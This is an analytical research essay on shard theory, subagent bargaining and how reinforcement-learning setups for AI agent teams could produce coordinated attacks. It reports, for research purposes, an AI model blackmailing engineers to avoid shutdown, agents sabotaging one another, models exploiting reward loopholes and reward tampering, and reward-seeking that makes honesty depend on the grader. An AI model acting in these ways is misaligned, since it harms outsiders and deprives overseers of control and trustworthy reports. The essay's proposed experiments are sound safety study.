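*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, uses friendship to explain the process. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and together they form a lasting influence on the person's decisions.

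*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) gives the example of a baby who at first acts at random. When a lollipop touches the baby's tongue, the reward strengthens whatever the brain has just been doing, including reaching for a red disc. Later the baby cries, somebody brings a lollipop close enough to reach, and the next reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Habits like these link up into a shard that steers the baby towards lollipops in more and more situations.

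Reinforcement learning in AI works in a similar way, by making the actions that came before a reward more likely. The trained model does not necessarily pursue the reward itself. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* gives the example of replacing the reward function with one that never rewards anything. With some training algorithms, the model would keep behaving as before. Beren (2022), in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, describes shards as cached behaviours, which the model repeats because they worked before.

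### From adding scores to negotiating

The modest version of the theory holds only that a model contains several influences, each active in situations like those in which rewards strengthened it. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* sketches how they might combine. Each active influence raises the scores of the actions it favours, the network's last layer adds up the scores, and the model turns the totals into probabilities. If sᵢ(a) is what influence i adds to the score of action a, then

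P(a) = (1/Z) × exp(s₁(a) + … + sₙ(a))

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a coding model can either sabotage a competitor's server or leave it alone. One influence, learned from rewards for finishing quickly, adds 2 to the score for sabotage. Another, learned from rewards for refusing to help hackers, adds 3 to the score for leaving the server alone. The model then chooses sabotage 27 per cent of the time. If the situation doesn't look enough like hacking, the second influence stays inactive and the figure rises to 88 per cent. An observer might wrongly conclude that the second influence had consented to the sabotage in return for something.

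A more ambitious version adds a world model, which predicts the results of different plans. Shards then "bid" for plans whose predicted results they favour. Reinforcement gradually makes the plans more consistent, because a model that keeps switching plans achieves little that any of its shards favour.

In the strongest version, large shards become intelligent enough to negotiate. Udell gives the example of a student who turns down a top law school for fear of becoming more selfish. In his account, the student's other shards foresee that law school would keep rewarding the selfish one, so they block the plan while they still can. In a short definition of the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 suggest that negotiation between shards could also explain akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. On this view, someone who alternates between binge drinking and avoiding bars has shards that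 negotiate badly.

None of these examples involves a trade. The student's other shards oppose the selfish one and give it nothing. Udell comes closer when he suggests that shards look for a common policy that satisfies each of them in the situations where it is active, since no shard objects to what the policy does elsewhere. Such a policy would be dangerous for a victim whose suffering activated none of the shards, but it isn't logrolling, because no shard has to support anything it dislikes.

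Turner has speculated that a very advanced AI's shards might agree to divide up the future according to each one's chances of winning an open conflict. The AI would then act as a single utility maximiser, although researchers dispute whether bargaining between subagents would have this result.

### An attempt to put numbers on shards

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to make the theory testable with two imaginary shards in a grid of rooms. Fatman favours eating doughnuts and Littleboy favours being thin. The number of bids each can make depends on the surroundings:

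| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut next door | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

With one doughnut in the room and another next door, Fatman has 15 bids if the contexts add and 50 if they multiply. The author leaves it to experiments to determine which is right, and whether shards can see one another's plans or commit to a deal. The reinforcement-learning agents available at the time may have been too simple to make commitments.

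A reader objected that the framework didn't seem to predict anything. The author gave the example of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Researchers could propose one shard that steers the agent toward the cheese and another that steers it toward the upper-right corner, then look for a fixed rule that links contexts to bids. The proposal would fail if no such rule predicted the agent's moves, or if the rule merely listed the agent's move in each situation.

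The table also suggests an obstacle to trade. Fatman is strongest near doughnuts, where it has most to gain, and Littleboy is strongest near mirrors. For a trade, each would need to control something that matters more to the other. A shard that already wins wherever it has a strong interest doesn't need to trade for support. The two would be evenly matched in a room with both a doughnut and a mirror, where each has 11 bids if contexts add, but with a single doughnut they would have only one issue to settle.

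### Objections to shard theory

Critics complain that the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* finds the definition so broad, at least for simple reinforcement learning, that it yields few falsifiable predictions. Turner himself has said that calling it a theory may have been a mistake. Its defenders value it more as a way of thinking, because it leads people to look at what training strengthens rather than assume that a model maximises reward.

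Genes influence many human values, which is another objection to Pope and Turner's view that people learn most of their values from scratch. The objection matters less for artificial networks, which usually start with random weights.

The most relevant objection is that shards may not stay separate. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, an online discussion from 2026, one participant expects the most strategic shard, or a group of them, to seize control eventually. The model would then have a single decider, and the remaining shards would have no votes to trade. Some summaries list this takeover as one of shard theory's own claims. Another participant thinks the theory describes present language models fairly well, but expects more intelligent ones to become maximisers or to treat reward as their goal. If so, internal trade is possible only for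 shards that are sophisticated enough to negotiate and haven't yet merged or lost out to a stronger one.

The finding that more capable models have more coherent preferences doesn't show whether a model's learned values, or shards, are negotiating with each other. A model might be coherent because one value dominates the others, but Udell expects a model whose shards negotiated perfectly to look much the same from outside, as though it were maximising a blend of their aims.

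### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote Lee and colleagues' paper on a mathematical model of subagents, has tried to work out how subagents ought to make decisions together. In his 2025 theory of coalitional agency, an agent consists of subagents that both cooperate and compete, and each subagent consists of smaller ones. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, so a stricter standard of consistency divides an agent into more and smaller subagents.

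The standard way to merge several utility maximisers is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo's example is Alice and Bob, who each value every additional cake equally. A weighted sum gives all the cakes to whichever of them has the higher weight. With equal weights, the sum is the same whoever gets them. One critic replied that they could then give the cakes to whoever was cheaper to supply, and both could expect more cake on average. Ngo answered that the loser would have a strong reason to back out after learning the result, and that both would have a reason to lie about their situation from the start.

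He therefore looks for procedures under which each subagent does best by following the rules, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. He suggests prediction markets for combining beliefs, auctions for choosing plans and votes for settling values. He considers voting rules such as the random ballot, in which every voter names an outcome and a draw decides whose choice takes effect.

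This rule gives A, B and C a reason to trade support. If each names only its own campaign, each loses 1/3 on average. If A and B each name both of their campaigns, each has a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 and a one-third chance of losing 2 from C's campaign, so each breaks even on average. C's average loss rises to 5/3. Ngo notes that random ballots encourage such bargaining, and that voters may start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions. He calls the theory vague and tentative. It concerns the procedures that rational subagents would choose, and these may be nothing like what training produces.

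### When every subagent gains from being combined

The model by Lee and colleagues makes part of this picture exact. It combines subagents' probability distributions by a weighted geometric average and measures their welfare by log-probability. The modest version of shard theory describes adding scores in a network's last layer, which amounts to the same calculation because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities.

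To prove that every subagent can gain once there are more than two outcomes, Lee and colleagues construct a group whose members share a favourite outcome. Each member also has a private outcome, to which it gives a small probability ε and the others give almost none. In a group of n members, "almost none" means ε raised to the power n + 1. With two members and an ε of 0.1, the numbers are:

| Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Geometric average | Plain average |
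|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared favourite | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 89.9% |
| Subagent 1's private outcome | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| Subagent 2's private outcome | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 5.05% |

On its own, each subagent has an expected score of −0.333. The geometric average raises each score to −0.204. Because it multiplies probabilities, an outcome becomes rare if even one subagent gives it a probability near zero, and the freed probability goes to the favourite outcome. The plain average lowers each score to −0.561 because it leaves the favourite's probability unchanged and makes each subagent's worst outcome much more likely than it would be under that subagent alone.

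The general formula for a subagent's gain is

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H measures how uncertain a distribution is, and KL measures how far the composite's distribution P is from the subagent's own Pᵢ. A subagent therefore gains if joining reduces uncertainty by more than the KL distance. In the example, the gain is 0.333 − 0.120 − 0.084, or about 0.129. A plain average of different distributions is always more uncertain than those distributions are on average, so the weighted sum of the subagents' gains is negative and at least one subagent must lose.

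In some groups, even a geometric average can't benefit every member. Suppose three subagents each give 98 per cent probability to a different outcome and 1 per cent to each of the other two. With equal weights, the composite gives every outcome one third, and each subagent's score falls from −0.11 to −3.08. Giving one subagent more weight helps it at the others' expense. Lee and colleagues prove that if such preferences are extreme enough, no weights let every member gain, as long as each keeps some minimum weight. A, B and C resemble this group, since each wants a different campaign.

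At the other extreme, subagents that all differ only very slightly from the composite generally can't all be strictly better off. The possible exception is a special case where the slight differences cancel out. For every subagent to gain, they generally need substantial differences as well as something in common.

### Why these gains are not gains from trade

The result depends on an unusual measure of welfare. Subagent 1 gives its private outcome a 10 per cent chance but would score better if that outcome never happened. It could reach −0.106 without any partner by always choosing the shared favourite, which is more than it gets from joining. Joining looks attractive only because, in the model, a subagent on its own keeps choosing outcomes according to its whole distribution. A subagent trained to predict an outcome also doesn't necessarily want it.

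The model also starts from a different baseline. Consider just the original two campaigns of A and B, which have four possible combinations. Lee and colleagues turn utilities into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results, and the same method gives these figures for A and B:

| Campaigns | A's pay-off | A's distribution | B's distribution | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
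| None | 0 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| A's only | +3 | 83.9% | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| B's only | −2 | 0.6% | 83.9% | 23.5% |
| Both | +1 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 38.7% |

Pooling makes running both campaigns the most likely result, which is what A and B would agree to in a logroll. Yet A's average payoff falls from 2.62 under its own distribution, which is what it would get if it controlled everything, to 0.62 under the pool, so by this measure A shouldn't join. In a vote, however, A's alternative to a deal is no campaign, which is worth 0. A logroll can therefore benefit its members even when, by the theorems' measure, the combination is a loss for all of them.

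The subagents can't make promises either, because their distributions are fixed. The geometric average gives each subagent something like a veto, but for the same reason they can't trade it. If one of them gives an outcome zero probability, the composite does too. Even a tiny probability has a strong effect. If one of two equally weighted subagents gives an attack a 50 per cent chance and the other gives it one in a million, the composite attacks about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent under a plain average.

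Describing a real model's behaviour as a pool of subagents would not show that the subagents exist. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of different subagents. They also show that a subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. They say that the parts in their mathematics need not correspond to any circuit or persona in a trained model.

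The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' account of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to show a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. They call the good persona Luigi and the opposed one Waluigi. Suppose a developer gives Luigi more weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. If the developer doesn't reduce the weight of any persona that agrees with Luigi, an opposed one has to gain weight to offset Luigi's extra influence. That gain follows from the requirement that overall behaviour barely change, and isn't a concession to Waluigi.

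Lee and colleagues also prove mathematically that, for a small enough change to the model, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. They report no experiment on a language model.

### What shards could withhold, pay or remember

Shards could plausibly meet the first condition for trading support, since different rewards may leave a model with different aims. Harm to outsiders poses no difficulty either, because a model can easily affect people whose losses don't activate any of its shards. It is harder to see how one shard could withhold support from another, reward it or keep track of a promise. The possibilities depend on the timescale:

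| Timescale | Veto | Payment | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | A very low score for an action | None obvious | Numbers passed from layer to layer |
| A chain of reasoning | Objecting to a plan or abandoning it | A concession elsewhere in the plan | The written text |
| Training | Avoiding situations that would strengthen another shard | Seeking out such situations | The model's parameters |

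A forward pass is one run through the network and produces one token. A shard can strongly oppose a token, but a favour in return would have to come in a later token, and something would have to preserve the promise until then. Bargaining also takes several steps, because one shard has to detect what another favours and respond to it. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting it into words. A high estimate would leave more room for hidden bargaining, but wouldn't show that any took place.

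A chain of reasoning gives shards much better conditions for trading. Suppose a model writes a plan to sabotage a rival's server, which serves its aim of finishing on time, and then to tell its user everything, which serves its aim of being honest. The model can refer back to both parts of the plan at every later step. This would be a logroll if the honest shard would have blocked the sabotage without the promised confession, and the hurried shard would have blocked the confession without the sabotage. However, writing the plan down doesn't force the model to follow it. Once the sabotage is done, the hurried shard has the same reason to drop the confession as A has to vote against B's campaign.

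During training, one shard could return another's support by steering the model towards situations in which the other's behaviour earns rewards, which would strengthen the other shard. For a deliberate trade, the model would need information about how training was changing it and some control over the situations it met. Udell's law student has both. A language model often has little control, because developers choose most of its tasks and rewards. The habit of reciprocating would also have to persist in the model's parameters, which depends on whether training reinforces that habit when the model earns a reward.

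### Evidence of conflict inside models

Turner cites a maze-solving network as evidence that real systems develop several shards. During training, the cheese it had to find was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the network reached it about 69 per cent of the time and often headed for the corner instead. This is good evidence of two competing influences. But the only issue between them was where to go next, and neither influence got anything in return when the other prevailed. One critic predicted that a stronger learning algorithm would find the cheese more reliably, which would leave less of a conflict to explain.

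Language models show some of the same dependence on context. In an experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, the strength of the models' preferences changed with the writing format. The modest version of shard theory would predict this, because different formats could activate different influences, but models that simply imitate how different kinds of writers express their preferences would show it too. The agents that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues studied often took one position in public and another in confidence, which could reflect two competing values or one model adapting to its audience.

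The example closest to external aggression comes from Anthropic's 2025 report that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail engineers in a pre-release test to avoid a shutdown. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to favour self-preservation and that later training on human preferences hadn't removed this. If so, self-preservation conflicted with the model's training to be harmless. The blackmail would be part of a logroll only if whatever in the model opposed it gave way in return for something else, and the report provides no evidence of such an exchange.

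An experimenter could look for such an exchange by removing one side of it. Suppose a model approves two hostile campaigns together, A's and B's, and each serves a different one of its values. A model that weighs all its values could do this without any bargaining. It might give A's interests a weight of 0.45, B's 0.45 and C's 0.10. A's campaign would then be worth 0.25 to the model by itself, so the model would still approve it if B's campaign were no longer available. If the model's values were trading support, it should reject A's campaign once B's was unavailable, provided that neither campaign affected the other's costs or benefits.

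## What end-to-end training prevents and what it leaves in place

In end-to-end training, a developer trains all parts of a system together on one measure of the final result. This shared training is the best reason to doubt that the parts of an AI system would trade support, since parts that share one score can't gain at one another's expense. But the score may leave out much of the harm an attack causes. Training can then teach the whole system to attack without any bargaining among its parts.

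### Parts that work at cross purposes

*Embedded Agency* described the underlying problem in 2019. An agent often has to break a hard task into smaller ones, so an agent that builds houses might create a sub-agent to build the stairs. A sub-agent that cares only about stairs may ruin the rest of the house to improve them, but one that cares about the whole house is a second house-builder inside the first, and its task is no smaller. The sub-agent therefore needs a limited goal that still refers back to the main one. Even then, it might try to convince the wider system that the stairs are good instead of building good stairs.

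Some of these conflicts would harm outsiders. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent suggests plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money. This is not a logroll, because the sub-agent misleads the agent and gives it nothing in return.

A developer can also create conflicting parts by accident. Training searches a huge range of possible programs, and the one it finds may pursue a goal of its own. For example, a search for something that makes good pizza might find a system that enjoys kneading dough. The two goals agree during training, because otherwise the search would have rejected the system, but they can diverge later. The paper recommends aiming for a unified system whose parts don't work at cross purposes, and the obvious way to try is to give every part the same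 reward.

### One reward for every part

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters θ to raise J, its expected reward. In the policy-gradient method, the direction of the adjustment is

∇J(θ) = E[(R − b) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where E is the average over episodes, R is the reward for a whole episode, b is a benchmark such as the average reward, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. The term ∇log π points in the direction that makes an action more likely. After an episode that scores above the benchmark, training makes all the actions in it more likely, and after one that scores below, less likely.

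The same R − b multiplies the gradient for every parameter. Suppose A, B and C are parts of one system whose reward R is the sum of their payoffs. If each campaign is worth 5, then running both A's and B's campaigns gives A and B 1 each, while C loses 4. R is therefore −2, compared with 0 for peace. The formula has no separate term for A's gain of 1. If the system runs the two campaigns in half of its episodes, the average reward is −1. With that average as the baseline b, R − b is −1 in the hostile episodes. Training then makes A less likely to vote for B's campaign and B less likely to vote for A's, by changing the parameters that produce those votes, wherever they are in the network.

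End-to-end training pushes the subagents towards a single objective, like the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. This leaves them nothing to trade, so the training does more than penalise a particular bargain.

But training improves a system in small steps, so it can miss an improvement that needs several changes at once. When the three campaigns share a victim, for example, the members lose 6 from the first and 3 from each of the others. If each campaign is worth 3.5, running all three scores −1.5. Dropping one lowers the score to −2, although dropping all three would raise it to 0. A system that starts by running all three would therefore learn to keep running them.

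Training also has little effect on behaviour that rarely occurs during it. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a deal between A and B occurs in one episode in a hundred, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no example of it, so those groups can't directly discourage it. A deal that would arise only in situations missing from training is not corrected at all.

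### When the reward leaves out the retaliation

The score of −2 assumes that the reward includes all 12 units of retaliation. A training episode usually ends when the task does, but a lawsuit or reprisal may come months later. If the reward includes none of the retaliation, the two campaigns score +10 and training makes them more common. All three campaigns would score +15.

Only some of the retaliation has to be missing. If the reward includes a fraction v of it, the two campaigns score

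10 − 12v

which is positive whenever v is below five sixths.

GRPO can make a small error as damaging as a large one, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose one episode in a group of four contains the two campaigns, and the other three are peaceful and score 0. The hostile episode's advantage is −1.73 if all the retaliation counts and +1.73 if none of it does. At a v of 0.8, the hostile episode scores only 0.4, but its advantage is still +1.73. In a real task, the episodes would also differ in other ways, which would widen the spread and shrink the advantage from a gain of 0.4.

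Even a reward that includes all the retaliation can favour an attack, because it leaves out the victims' losses. If each campaign is worth 7, the pair scores +2 while the victims lose 20. The reward would have to include at least a tenth of those losses to prevent the attack. If A and B trade as separate subagents, stopping them would take charges totalling 45 per cent of the victims' losses, because A and B ignore C's loss, which a shared reward would count.

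If the shared reward omits the harm from retaliation, end-to-end training removes the need for a trade but doesn't prevent the aggression. B opposed A's campaign because retaliation would do it 2 units of harm. With that harm left out, B's score rises by as much as A's, so B supports the campaign without needing anything in return. A search for secret bargains would find none, even though the system might be attacking more people than A and B would have attacked by trading.

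Models do find gaps of this kind. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with different loopholes, including a flawed measure of success and a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. A reward that leaves out harm to a victim is also a flawed measure of success, though none of the four games was about attacking anyone.

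Some evidence suggests that a better reward can influence behaviour beyond the cases it covers. OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic conversations, and found that the models also behaved better in other settings and continued to do so under adversarial pressure. If concern for outsiders spreads in the same way, a developer might not need to include every possible victim's loss in the reward. But a team of agents that could profit from an attack would be a harder test than a conversation.

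### Habits that spread along with the reward

The policy gradient gives credit to everything that the model did in a successful episode, including actions that contributed nothing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out what happens to a trait that the reward doesn't target. If T is the average level of the trait, then one training step changes it by

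ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures the trait in a particular output and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to be the ones that become more likely. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population. A further term is needed only if the same output can show more or less of the trait after the update.

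Suppose agents return a favour in 30 per cent of successful episodes and 10 per cent of unsuccessful ones, and half of the episodes succeed. They therefore return favours in 20 per cent of all episodes. If training multiplies the probability of each successful episode by 1.1 and of each unsuccessful one by 0.9, that share rises to 21 per cent. This happens whether or not returning favours contributed to the success.

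Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. In runs where they were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely predicted how this tendency grew.

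A purchasing agent could learn in the same way to approve a sales agent's plans because most of them are good, and then approve an attack. That would be deference rather than logrolling, and the experiment had no second agent to return a favour. In a simpler simulation, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait can't spread if none of the available actions show it, so some reciprocity would have to exist before training could amplify it.

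Both a behaviour's initial frequency and the reward associated with it therefore matter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used these two quantities to predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning, and compared the predictions with 318 training runs. Its equation, borrowed from population genetics, tracks a behaviour's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the log-odds rise by a steady 0.05 per batch, the behaviour takes about 92 batches to go from 1 per cent of outputs to 50 per cent. Starting from one in a million, it would take about 276 batches, provided it was sampled at all. A developer could make a similar forecast for trading support by counting how often agents do it before reinforcement learning and comparing the rewards of episodes with and without it.

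The variety of training tasks may determine which habits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

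If training is split equally among a hundred environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 1 per cent of the episodes, whereas trying to work out what the grader wants might help in all of them. Training would reinforce returning favours that widely only if partners who could repay them appeared in many environments. So varied training may favour a single aim over a network of bargains, though that aim could be reward itself.

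### Models that side with their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning produces such an aim. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To instil a belief about what the grader rewards, they trained the model further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that presented the claim as fact, because the model might not believe a claim it only read in a prompt.

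Each test used two copies of a model. One learned that the grader rewards a certain way of writing Python code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies wrote code in the first way:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the other authority prefers it

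If the rates were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points. The conflict between authorities is essential because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might adopt it, assuming that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader across three choices of coding style. When the test set users, developers and a fictional EU law against one another, the gaps stayed close to zero.

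The later version's honesty also depended more on what the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. The later version was much more likely to keep its promise if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty than if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. An early version showed only a small difference. A second test, in which the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

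Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its scoring, and this version's grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which had picked up the habit less strongly. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the measure correctly identified whom each model favoured.

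Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. The o3 result may depend on the amount or type of training.

Reward-seeking could make logrolling more or less likely in a team of agents. If all the agents seek the approval of one grader, they have a common aim and little to trade, though they would also support any attack they expected the grader to reward. If each agent has its own grader, their aims differ, which helps meet the first condition for logrolling. The promise test is relevant to the third condition, because a reward-seeking A might return B's support if it expected the grader to reward kept promises, even if the two would never meet again. The grader would then be the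 third party that enforces the deal, probably without its designer intending this.

### Three ways to train a team

A developer can give all agents in a team the same reward, score each on its own results, or train only the orchestrator. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys such methods. Of the 84 works in the survey's collection, which also includes benchmarks and older research, ten use a shared reward, four use individual rewards and fifteen combine several kinds. For A's and B's campaigns, again worth 5 each, the three approaches give these scores:

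| Training method | Whose score shapes learning | Retaliation counted | Retaliation left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The whole team's | −2 | +10 |
| Each agent on its own results | A's and B's own | +1 each | +5 each |
| Orchestrator over frozen workers | The orchestrator's, if it gets the team total | −2 | +10 |

Each agent has to learn from a shared reward whether its own actions helped. In an episode where A and B launch their campaigns and C votes no, C still gets the same −2, so that episode trains C to oppose attacks less often. The error averages out over many episodes, but this takes longer with larger teams. Zhang reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. At that scale, a single score at the end would give almost no information about any one approval.

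One way to divide the credit is to compare the actual total with what it would have been without each agent's contribution. Without A's votes, neither campaign passes and the total is 0, so A's contribution is −2. B's is also −2, and C's is 0. These add up to −4, twice the actual loss. The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join, which gives A and B −1 each and C 0.

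Precise credit makes training more efficient, but it can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. If the reward leaves out the retaliation, the Shapley values become +5 for A, +5 for B and 0 for C, and A and B learn more quickly to attack. The methods are also much less precise about individual messages than about agents. In Zhang's collection, 23 works assign credit or another training signal to agents and only two to messages, and only one of those two estimates what would have happened without a particular message. An offer to trade votes would usually get the same credit as the rest of the conversation.

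**Individual rewards.** Scoring each agent on its own results gives A and B different objectives, but doesn't guarantee that they will learn to trade. If an episode contains only one simultaneous vote on both campaigns, A still scores higher by withholding its support, so training teaches it to refuse the trade. Training can reinforce the trade only if the episode lasts long enough for B to respond to A's choice, or if something links their votes. Short episodes therefore discourage trades by leaving no time for support to be returned, but they also remove the retaliation that would deter an attack.

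A mixed reward can remove the incentive to trade. If A's reward gives a weight of w to the team's total and 1 − w to its own payoff, the two campaigns bring it

(1 − w) × 1 + w × (−2) = 1 − 3w

so A stops gaining from the deal once w reaches a third. If the retaliation is missing, the same mixture gives A 5 + 5w, and every increase in w makes the attack more attractive.

*E³-Orch* (2026) updates the orchestrator's parameters and leaves the workers unchanged, treating them as part of the environment. It rewards the orchestrator for good results, low resource use and plans that the workers can execute. This training therefore leaves in place any aims that the workers already have.

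The orchestrator learns to get good results from the workers without changing them. If a worker cooperated only when the plan included something it wanted, the orchestrator could learn to include it, much as an agenda setter bundles measures to win votes. When the orchestrator's reward counts retaliation, bundling A's and B's campaigns lowers that reward by 2, so training discourages the bundle. When the reward leaves out retaliation, the same bundle raises it by 10. The workers don't need to learn to bargain, because the orchestrator has learned what each will accept.

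Developers reveal little about which method they use for their commercial agent teams. Zhang considers Moonshot's Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explain how their agents work in parallel, but not whether the developers used reinforcement learning to train them to coordinate.

### Goals that arrive after training

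Even a team whose members all trained on one reward can acquire conflicting goals after training. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests orchestrators that create sub-agents during a task. The orchestrator gives each sub-agent a role, tools, a prompt and an underlying model, which can differ between sub-agents. The team that does the work may therefore not have existed during training. Kimi K2.6 also has an experimental feature for coordinating agents from different vendors, and those agents are unlikely to have shared a training run.

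Shared training doesn't stop instructions from setting agents against each other. The three copies that Anthropic told to convert a program into different languages had the same parameters, but they still sabotaged one another's work. Training a model to follow instructions can make such conflict more likely, because an agent told to maximise sales and another told to minimise the cost of stock will each do what their owner asked. A role description alone may have less effect, since models often ignore the incentives their roles suggest.

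A developer could reduce the problem by putting the overall goal into every agent's instructions, but an agent that has to consider the whole business before approving a purchase no longer has a narrow job. A short instruction such as "keep the company's interests in mind" adds less to the job, but it leaves the agent to work out whether an attack would benefit the company, and it doesn't mention the victim.

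### Telling the cases apart

An experimenter could find out what training removes by measuring two things as it proceeds. One is the attack rate. The other is a support gap, modelled on the grader gap:

support gap = rate at which A backs B's measure when B backs A's − rate when B doesn't

The students in Fischbacher and Schudy's open ballots had a gap of roughly 34 to 43 percentage points on the second bill. For the AI system, the experimenter would have to choose measures that don't make each other more or less burdensome, so that A has no other reason to respond to what B does.

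| | Attacks stop | Attacks continue |
|---|---|---|
| Support gap falls to zero | Training has removed both the trade and the aggression | The system attacks without trading support |
| Support gap remains | The parts may still trade support for peaceful measures | The parts may be trading support for attacks |

The experimenter could find out why by training three teams from the same starting point with different rewards, with campaigns worth 5 and several rounds of voting in each episode. The first team shares a reward that counts all the retaliation, and should learn not to attack. The second shares a reward that leaves out the retaliation, and should attack with a support gap near zero. In the third, the retaliation counts, but each agent is scored on its own payoff. If the third team attacks and has a large support gap, training has taught its members to trade. If it doesn't, the incentives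 in the example weren't enough to produce a logroll.

The experimenter would still need to check whether the first team's restraint depends on the grader. Following Højmark and colleagues, the experimenter could train one copy of the team on documents stating that the grader counts harm to outsiders, and another on documents stating that it ignores them. If only the second copy attacked, training would have taught the agents what the grader penalises without making them care about the harm. Finally, the experimenter would give the agents separate targets, such as sales and purchasing costs, and measure the support gap again. If a gap appeared only then, the instructions would have caused it.
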